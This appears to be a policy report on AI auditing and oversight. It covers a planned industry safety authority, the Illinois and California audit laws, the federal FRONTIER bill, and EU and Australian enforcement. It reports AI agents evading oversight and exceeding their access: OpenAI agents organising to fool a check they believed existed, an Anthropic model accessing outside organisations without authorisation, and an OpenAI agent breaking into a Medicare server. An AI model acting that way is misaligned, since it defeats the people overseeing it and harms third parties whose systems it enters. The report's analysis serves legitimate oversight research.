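As 李 explains in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, the authority's four main jobs would be to support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also run tests itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some of that work. Membership was also undecided.

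Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, was under discussion for a leadership post. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, were possible scientific advisers. Some of the people under discussion had not yet been approached, so the list is little guide to who will take part. The field is so small that both possible advisers have ties to organizations the body could affect. If they took the posts, Barnes would be advising a body that might accredit METR, and Christiano would be advising on standards for OpenAI.

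No launch had been reported by early December 2026. The companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31 to hire auditors, so they will probably choose them before the authority can accredit any.

### What the planned authority would lack

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with the authority, as the anonymous sources describe it.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned authority |
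|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for US brokerages | Voluntary at first; later, all frontier models sold in the US need to pass | Three founders; rules undecided |
| Public supervisor | SEC | US government | None |
| Board | Independent majority | Independent majority | Not known |
| Money | Compulsory fees | Mostly from industry | Not known |
| What it checks | Members' conduct | Mainly models, before release | Undecided; it may leave testing to others |
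| Strongest penalty | A permanent bar from the business | Exclusion from the US market, once review is compulsory | Not known |
| Appeals | FINRA, then the SEC and the courts | Not specified | Not known |
| Protection from antitrust law | Yes, through its legal status | Not specified | None reported |

FINRA's power depends on the law that makes brokers join. A barred brokerage has to stop trading, but an AI company that left the authority could keep training and selling models. It would suffer some damage to its reputation and might lose some customers who wanted a certified supplier. The authority could write members' duties into a contract with financial penalties, but members would have to agree to those penalties first.

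The authority would also have nobody above it to step in if it failed to act. In FINRA's case, the SEC can reject its rules, overturn its decisions and bring its own cases. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan in which no public agency has a role and the authority's enforcement powers are still undefined.

Even a law like FINRA's might not make the largest penalty, closing a company, credible. FINRA can bar one brokerage because customers have thousands of others. A body that oversaw a dozen frontier developers would hesitate to close one that hospitals and government departments relied on, just as regulators hesitate to close a Big Four accounting firm. Thomas suggests smaller penalties, such as suspending a single model that a company released without finishing the required tests. These would be less disruptive and much easier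 to impose.

### Whether the companies would control it

Capture often works through small technical decisions that few outsiders notice. Suppose the authority's board has to set the threshold for a frontier model, and a founding company's next release would fall just above it. The board could raise the threshold slightly, citing doubts about the benchmark, and the model would escape review without anyone taking a bribe or breaking a rule.

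Thomas answers that every form of regulation faces this danger and that companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A formal body would at least have to propose its rules in public. If the reports are accurate, the phone call between Zuckerberg and Trump supports the first point, because government oversight was also open to private influence.

But Thomas's remedies depend on a public agency that approves independent directors, reviews rules and intervenes when the body is too lenient. The planned authority has no such agency overseeing it. Its founders could still give outsiders most of the board seats, as FINRA does. The industry's existing body, the Frontier Model Forum, does not do this. Its *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from its member companies.

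An independent majority can also weaken over time. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 proposal published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describe concerns about "composition drift" at FINRA, where public directors' changing conflicts of interest can pull the board away from public priorities. This could happen quickly in AI, because developers would like to hire directors with the right expertise.

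### Smaller and open-source developers

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The big companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated review. Axios expects start-ups and open-source developers to have a much harder time. They had already complained about being left out, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), which reported on the federal government's unpublished rules.

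Hassabis's main reply is the exemption for models below the frontier. Thomas adds that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so any company that trains one can also afford the paperwork. Both replies are persuasive for a start-up with a modest model, but less so if the threshold stays fixed while ordinary models improve, because models from small companies and universities would eventually cross it. Updating the threshold regularly would prevent this, but the same body would have to make the updates.

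Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a standard treats open models fairly. A closed developer can pass a test by adding a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filter, so testers would have to judge the model without one. An open model could then fail where an equally capable closed one passed. That result might fairly reflect the danger, or it might just be convenient for companies that sell closed models. To tell which, outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the standard, including what harm the open model could do beyond what is already possible with other models.

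Open-source developers would have seats on the board that Hassabis proposed. Under the reported plan for the authority, Meta and many open-source developers would not face the first round of reviews but could be reviewed later. They should have a say in the rules before then, because if they join only after their models qualify for review, the founders will already have written standards suited to closed models.

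### Competition law and companies that stay out

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest violations. FINRA can set common rules for rival brokerages because Congress gave the arrangement a legal basis. A private authority that told its members to delay their models would have no such protection, and the slowdown Hassabis mentions would carry an even greater legal risk.

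Lawfare and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) both describe AI companies' fear that working together on safety will lead to antitrust investigations. The law has become harder to interpret because the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, pointed this out in May and wants explicit legal protection for joint work on AI safety and security.

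That protection should be limited. Sharing test methods and accrediting auditors pose little threat to competition, especially if any developer can take part. Agreeing on release dates is far more dangerous because it could protect the members' profits as well as the public. A public supervisor could approve such agreements case by case. Without one, the authority's lawyers will probably steer it towards legally safer tasks, which are useful but don't include stopping a release.

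The authority also cannot bind companies that stay out. In the earlier example of five developers, a practice cost each company $2 million, plus $2 million for every rival that skipped it. If only three joined the authority and adopted the practice, each would pay $6 million for a private benefit of $4 million. The authority would need expected penalties of more than $2 million to keep them from dropping it. If all five had to join and adopted the practice, each would pay only $2 million for the same benefit, so the authority would not need penalties to keep them from dropping it.

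If review were a condition of sale in the United States, it would cover most outsiders, including foreign companies that want American customers. Kahn notes that it would not cover a model that another government built for its own military. An American standards body could not solve that problem alone, but it could offer test methods for other countries to use.

### Keeping dangerous findings secret

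An examiner of frontier models could discover information that would help a hostile state attack a power grid, whereas a FINRA examiner's report on a fraud would contain nothing of that kind. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Testing the models on each developer's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, would reduce the risk by keeping the models in separate places, but it would make the testers more dependent on the companies.

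Publishing every finding would be reckless, but a body that could keep any finding secret might hide its own failures. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see a rating, the developer would see confidential findings, and only people with security clearance would see the details of a model's most dangerous abilities. They want these levels settled before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

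The planned authority would struggle to follow this scheme without the government, which controls security clearances and decides what to classify. It could still publish ratings, but ratings with no explanation are hard to challenge, so a separate team with access to the evidence would need to recheck a sample of them.

### Splitting the work among separate bodies

FINRA writes rules, examines firms and punishes them. Nguyen and colleagues think that an AI body should not combine so many roles, and they would separate three functions from the start:

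- **Specifications.** Whoever defines what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Common tools would make different evaluators' results comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest organisations would run the tests. The research institute RAND could contribute experience with classified work, for example, while the Center for Democracy and Technology contributed expertise in civil rights.

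The companies would also sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to evaluators' access, including access to models used only internally. This would prevent a company from quietly shutting out an evaluator while still taking credit for its donation. It would also fix one of the main weaknesses of METR's reviews, their dependence on new invitations, and would cover the internal models that Hassabis's proposal misses.

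The separation deals well with the most obvious conflict of interest. If a developer's own money paid for the definition of "safe", the developer could try to soften it without interfering with a test. But choices about infrastructure can also affect whether a model is judged safe. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use ten times as many tokens, their performance on simulated attacks rose sharply. A shared testing tool with a low default token budget would make models look weaker and therefore safer, even if the definition of "safe" stayed the same. The independent body that writes the specifications would need to control settings like these.

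Nguyen and colleagues also want early certificates to cover a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a model can change after it is tested and the science of testing is immature. This would bring an AI body closer to what FINRA does well. An examiner could check every few months that a developer still monitors its training runs, without having to declare any particular model safe.

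Their proposal leaves enforcement mostly open. Separate bodies could write a good standard, build reliable tools and find a serious fault in a model, but the developer could still release it if none of them had the power to stop the release. Dividing the work would also make it harder to assign responsibility. If an evaluator missed a dangerous ability, it could blame the tools, and the toolmakers could blame the specification. Each body would need a written duty to report problems in the others' work, and someone outside all three would need the power to act on those reports.

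## State laws on AI audits in Illinois, California and Virginia

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not be backed by law, but some American states have started to legislate on AI audits. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has written rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one, and Virginia has chosen to study the issue.

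### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act were the first state laws written for frontier developers. Their main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

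*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that public bodies can check.

Verification is the weak part of these laws because neither state requires an outside audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year, with the results sent to the attorney general. Lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the state may never find out about a violation unless an employee speaks up or something visibly goes wrong.

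### What Illinois will require

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state's Senate by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

The law uses the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold excludes a company that trains a very capable model but sells little, such as Safe Superintelligence. The computing threshold may also become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power.

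From January 1, 2028, each covered company must publish a framework and follow it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company protects model weights and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule would end most of the unannounced changes that Zhu found, if companies are honest about which changes are material.

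The yearly audit also begins in 2028. The auditor must judge whether the company substantially complied with these duties, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The report must name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe their methods.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat's old system. But Illinois prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The law does not define "financial interest", so an auditor that also sold the company consulting services might argue that it had none. The law also does not limit how many years an auditor can stay or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job at the company.

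Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the company publishes. The company can require them to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable for protecting trade secrets, but they could hinder ordinary checks. For example, an auditor comparing thousands of training runs with the monitor's logs needs to load both lists into a computer, which the company would have to provide.

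The company receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions, and even the attorney general has no automatic right to see the redacted text. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal is stronger on this point because outside evaluators would publish their reviews themselves and would have to give an opinion on whether the company's redactions were appropriate.

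### Would Illinois have heard about the Hugging Face attack?

Illinois also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents is a useful test of how the law defines such an incident.

Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The attack could otherwise count only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

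OpenAI's agents organised projects to fool a check they believed existed. A prosecutor could argue that this qualifies as a reportable incident, while the company could reply that the check was imaginary or that the episode did not raise the risk of catastrophe. One of the most serious incidents so far might therefore have gone unreported under a law written for such events. Removing the law's words about death and injury would largely fix this.

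### Half an hour of revenue

Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law's main duties. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can be fined if it skips the audit, fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about its safety practices or does not follow its own framework.

The $3 million maximum penalty equals roughly 32 minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, and a little over two days of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Because the maximum is flat, it is about 100 times larger relative to revenue for the smaller company.

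The fine is also small compared with the cost of complying. In the adoption formula's running example, a company saved $6 million a year by not monitoring its training runs, so even a $3 million fine that was certain to be imposed would not change its decision. The audit alone may cost more than the maximum fine of $1 million for a first missed audit, because *Frontier AI Auditing* put the price of a moderately thorough one at $1 million or more.

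However, the half-hour comparison leaves out several costs, including fines for multiple violations. If the attorney general counted three separate lapses in monitoring, the fines could reach $7 million ($1 million plus $3 million plus $3 million), more than the company saved. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether 40 unmonitored runs are one violation or 40.

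Companies could also face private lawsuits. People cannot sue under the Illinois law, but it does not affect their rights under other laws. A published audit could help their case, because a company that ignored its auditor's warning would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw the danger.

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, alleges in part that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If an auditor had earlier told OpenAI in writing that its monitor did not cover reinforcement learning, the company would have found it harder to defend itself.

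Reputation could matter more than either. Hospitals, banks and government departments may hesitate to buy from a company whose published audit describes serious deviations, and losing one large contract could cost the company far more than $3 million. This depends on the redacted report containing enough detail to damage the company's reputation.

The Illinois law does not require a company to fix the problems its auditor finds, and it gives the state no power to suspend a model because of a bad audit. A fine or lawsuit would not stop a dangerous model right away either. The next yearly audit may be the first time anyone outside the company checks whether it fixed the problems.

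### Licensing the checkers

California has instead started with the people who do the checking. Its approach comes from a theory called regulatory markets, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark applied to AI in April 2023. Under their proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry has to hire one. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government checks their results and revokes the licences of those that fail.

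This arrangement could help with two common problems in AI law. Legislators write rules slowly, and government pay makes it hard to hire people who understand the technology. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a market in verification would attract former AI engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes. Each firm would also build a track record that others could judge.

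Fathom's proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's. It would reward companies that choose to hire a private regulator, whereas Hadfield and Clark would require them to. The reward has been the most disputed part of Fathom's plan.

### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Fathom sponsored SB 813, Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to create IVOs in California. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces how successive drafts gave certified companies less and less protection.

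| Version | Who approves the checkers | Effect in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version | Attorney general | Certification is a defence against liability |
| Next version | Attorney general | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person can try to overcome |
| Later version | A new state commission | None |
| Amendments of July 2026 | The commission | A court can consider an audit, but the audit does not settle the case |
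| Signed law | The state's Government Operations Agency | The same |

Suppose a certified AI system gives a factory dangerous instructions and a worker is hurt. Under the first version, the developer could defeat the worker's claim by showing that the system was certified at the time. Under the second, the worker would need enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Under the signed law, the court considers the audit along with the other evidence and decides how much weight to give it.

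A hypothetical example shows how much the developer lost. If it expects to pay $40 million in damages, a complete defence saves it the full amount, and a presumption that defeats half of the claims saves it $20 million. If an audit merely helps in court and reduces damages by 10%, it saves $4 million, so a $5 million certificate no longer saves more than it costs. California may therefore get few volunteers unless customers or insurers ask for certification.

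Still, removing the complete defence was probably right. With it, a developer would have no financial reason, as far as these lawsuits go, to spend even $1 million on a repair that would prevent $10 million in injuries. Every certificate would also be equally valuable, so companies would look for the easiest one to get. A court that weighs the audit can ask what the auditor examined, which gives developers a reason to choose a thorough auditor.

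Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest than the earlier drafts. It drops the seven-member commission and the commission's two planned levels of safety standards. Instead, it gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose that status.

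Independent verification organizations (IVOs) can charge the companies they assess market rates that do not depend on the result. The law states that no developer has to use an IVO, and Sen. McNerney's office calls the arrangement a voluntary framework.

Critics reasonably doubted that the commission's seven members could write standards for AI in medicine, finance and every other field. But dropping the commission left California without a target for how safe a model must be. The signed law mainly requires auditors to be competent and independent, and lets each IVO propose its own tests. In Hadfield and Clark's theory, private regulators compete to meet a target the government has set. Without one, two IVOs could both follow the law and disagree about whether the same model is safe enough.

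### A public list of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI company's compliance with state law without first joining a public register. The signed text, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives it, also sets rules for how registered auditors behave:

- Auditors may not check systems or controls that they helped design or run, which would have ruled out part of Andersen's work for Enron.
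- People working on an audit may not seek, discuss or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- An auditing firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the work under audit.
- Every report has to describe what the auditor could not assess and any important gaps in access.

The last rule is especially useful. OpenAI probably gave METR many more transcripts because METR had the right to describe the limits of its evidence, and AB 1405 makes that kind of disclosure mandatory.

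An earlier draft of the job rule barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after an audit. The signed version lets them start negotiating a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. Because auditors are so scarce, a six-month ban would have been a reasonable compromise.

Registration also proves very little about an auditor's skill. Auditors submit their procedures, qualifications and a description of up to 500 words, but the agency does not test them. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards. If a complaint about an auditor proves true, the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board instead.

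The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running the register under an earlier version of the bill. That is a high cost for a register with few names on it. In July 2026, the Assembly committee's review found that no California law required an outside AI audit. Bills to require audits of companion chatbots were still under debate.

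### Virginia's study

Virginia has taken the smallest step of the three states. Its HB 797 provides for a study and does not commit the state to either Illinois's or California's approach. The study would be most useful if it collected facts that Illinois and California had to guess at, such as how many firms could audit a frontier developer today and what a thorough audit would cost.

Other states are trying similar ideas. TechNet, a technology trade association, pointed to an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut when it opposed SB 813. It warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of good practice.

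### Auditing a company against its own rules

Illinois specifies which subjects companies must cover in their frameworks but not how safe they must be, so a careful company can fare worse in an audit than a careless one. Suppose one developer promises to monitor every training run above 10,000 chip-hours and misses eight out of 400, while another promises to monitor runs "where appropriate" and monitors only 100 out of 400. The second developer may get a clean report, while the first developer's auditor has to consider whether the eight missed runs are a material deviation, and the attorney general could fine the first developer for breaking its framework.

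The law has a few protections against this. The auditor has to assess internal controls even if the framework is vague, and the company cannot make misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company also has to describe in its framework how it uses national, international and industry standards. If the planned industry authority or a government body writes a good standard for monitoring, readers of the framework would at least be able to see whether the company ignored it.

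Still, Illinois could improve the audit with one short amendment that let an agency set minimum requirements for frameworks.

### Choosing a lenient certifier

Licensing has a different weakness, because a developer that only wants the certificate has reason to choose a lenient certifier. Suppose a model has a fault that, if found, would delay its release at a cost of $50 million. A strict certifier would find the fault 80% of the time and a lenient one 20% of the time, so the expected cost of delay is $40 million with the strict certifier and $10 million with the lenient one. Such a developer would choose the lenient certifier even if the strict one worked for free.

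The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. If leniency earns a certifier an extra $5 million and losing its licence would cost it $40 million in future profits, leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of losing the licence exceeds one in eight. A regulator could make the chance that high, but only by rechecking some of the certifier's work. Waiting for certified models to cause disasters would be far too slow, because a lenient certifier might go years without one.

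California's law requires the agency to plan for suspending IVOs, but it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of their assessments. Gujarat's experience suggests this is a serious omission. An IVO also has to send the agency and legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding, which might reveal a conflict of interest but would not reveal careless work.

### Too few auditors

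Both routes depend on AI auditing, a profession that barely exists. Business groups that opposed AB 1405, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, oversight and resources. They had an interest in avoiding audits, but their description was mostly accurate. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to requiring audits was the lack of a system for deciding who could do them.

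California organises the auditing profession first, while Illinois requires the audits first and expects demand to produce the auditors. The Illinois order has some merit, because few people will train as auditors if nobody has to pay for audits. A fixed date also gives developers time to try a practice audit, which Levi and colleagues suggest they consider.

The first audits could be shallow. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none specific to AI exist yet. An auditor also needs experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, but a large accounting firm might meet this requirement by hiring a few consultants. And since the law sets no minimum assurance level, a company could ask for the least demanding audit its auditor will sign.

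The Illinois and California schedules also fit together poorly. Illinois's audits start in January 2028, just as California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before that state's register opens. The first Illinois auditors will probably establish practices that carry over to California. Illinois could reduce this problem by encouraging companies to choose auditors that already meet California's independence rules.

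### The federal FRONTIER bill

A bill in Congress would combine the two routes and override much of what the states have done. Its leading sponsors, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, drew it from a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, July 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would set up two kinds of check. Large developers, including those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. Auditors would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents.

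Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

This would fix several weaknesses of the Illinois law. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies could not write all their own rules. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have been much harder to leave out.

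Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued. In the monitoring example, a week-long violation could cost the company more than the $6 million it saved in a year. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, although that is still under 1% of a $50 billion annual revenue.

The bill would also penalise lenient certifiers by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. Ignoring a suspension could cost up to $10 million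 a day.

IVOs would apply a much weaker standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $60 billion in benefits. A 5% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $50 billion, so the model would pass. At 7%, the expected loss would be $70 billion and the model would fail. No current test can distinguish a 5% risk from a 7% risk, and many people would consider both unacceptable. Compliance with a fixed limit on the risk would also be hard to measure, but a company could not meet that limit by predicting larger profits or more cures for disease.

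Officials would review the computing threshold at least every two years and take account of better algorithms, but they could only raise it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, officials could not lower the threshold to include them.

### What federal pre-emption would do

The federal FRONTIER bill would pre-empt state law by barring states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says this clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. California's newer laws might survive, since AB 1405 regulates auditors and SB 813 places no duty on developers.

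A single national rule would save companies from filing similar reports in several states. Congress could also do this while leaving the state laws in place, by relying on clauses like the one in Illinois's law. That clause lets a state agency accept compliance with a federal law instead of the state law, provided the federal law requires audits and incident reports that are at least as strict.

Judged only on its audits, the FRONTIER bill as written would be a good replacement for the Illinois law. The risk is that Congress might weaken or delay the audits but keep the pre-emption of state law. The bill gives large developers up to a year to publish their frameworks and get their first audit, so if pre-emption began immediately, developers could have fewer duties during that time than they have now. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement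 begins. State attorneys general would still have some role, because the bill lets them receive incident reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on July 23, and it was still pending there in early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached a full House vote. If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

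## Public regulators in the European Union and Australia

The European Union already has many of the powers that the FRONTIER bill would create. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine companies that break the rules. Australia announced its own regulator in November but has not yet introduced a bill.

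### What the EU asks of the most capable models

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the company's revenue. By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois and California. The Commission can add others that it considers equally capable.

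Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets them do all the testing themselves. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

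Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate a model before release for each systemic risk. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. There are two exceptions:

- The developer can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process.
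- The developer looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint one. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic, because evaluators are scarce, but it is easy to abuse. A company that offered low pay or very little access might get no suitable applicants. The AI Office would have to look at the terms of the offer to tell whether the search was genuine.

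To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk and experience testing models for it. They also need good information security and must agree to protect trade secrets. Nobody accredits them, so each developer decides who meets these criteria and usually pays the evaluator it picks.

The code is stronger on what happens after release. Signatories promise to give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to take legal action against them for testing in good faith.

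The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

The Act still binds companies that don't sign the code, and the Commission has warned them to expect more requests for information. But Meta has not accepted the code's rule on outside evaluators. It has promised to hire an external auditor under the voluntary White House accord, while the Act lets it test its own models.

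### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office usually has to start by asking a company for documents. If the response is not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be liable for a misleading answer.

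For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine of 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest fine for a single violation in Illinois. In the adoption formula's running example, a company saves $6 million by not monitoring its training runs. If it expected a $1.5 billion fine, monitoring would be worthwhile once the combined chance of detection and punishment (q × d) exceeded 0.4%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expected a $15 million fine, the chance would have to exceed 40% for monitoring to be worthwhile.

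The AI Office may struggle to reach 40%. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues estimate that testing a model for a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. With a dozen auditors per threat, the whole unit could work on three threats at a time. The paper also gives a rough first estimate that a public body overseeing an AI industry the size of America's in 2024 would need hundreds of auditing staff.

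Enforcement has nevertheless begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

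In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor their models' use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post on the same story, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

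If the EU AI Act applies, the AI Office, unlike METR's investigators, can ask why OpenAI's safeguards failed. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which may cover the internal test during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test counts as real-world once it reaches another company's servers. OpenAI could reply that it never intended a real-world test. If OpenAI won that argument, the EU's strongest powers would not apply to the stage of development at which some of the most serious incidents so far have occurred.

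The Commission has not announced a fine, restriction or recall, and there is no public evidence yet that its requests changed what either company does.

### The Medicare incident in Australia

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It first tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then got the Medicare server to run its commands. It read some program files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file behind.

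The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the government said that the data consisted of totals that it had since published. The delay in reporting was more worrying:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
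| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Staff notice the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have heard |

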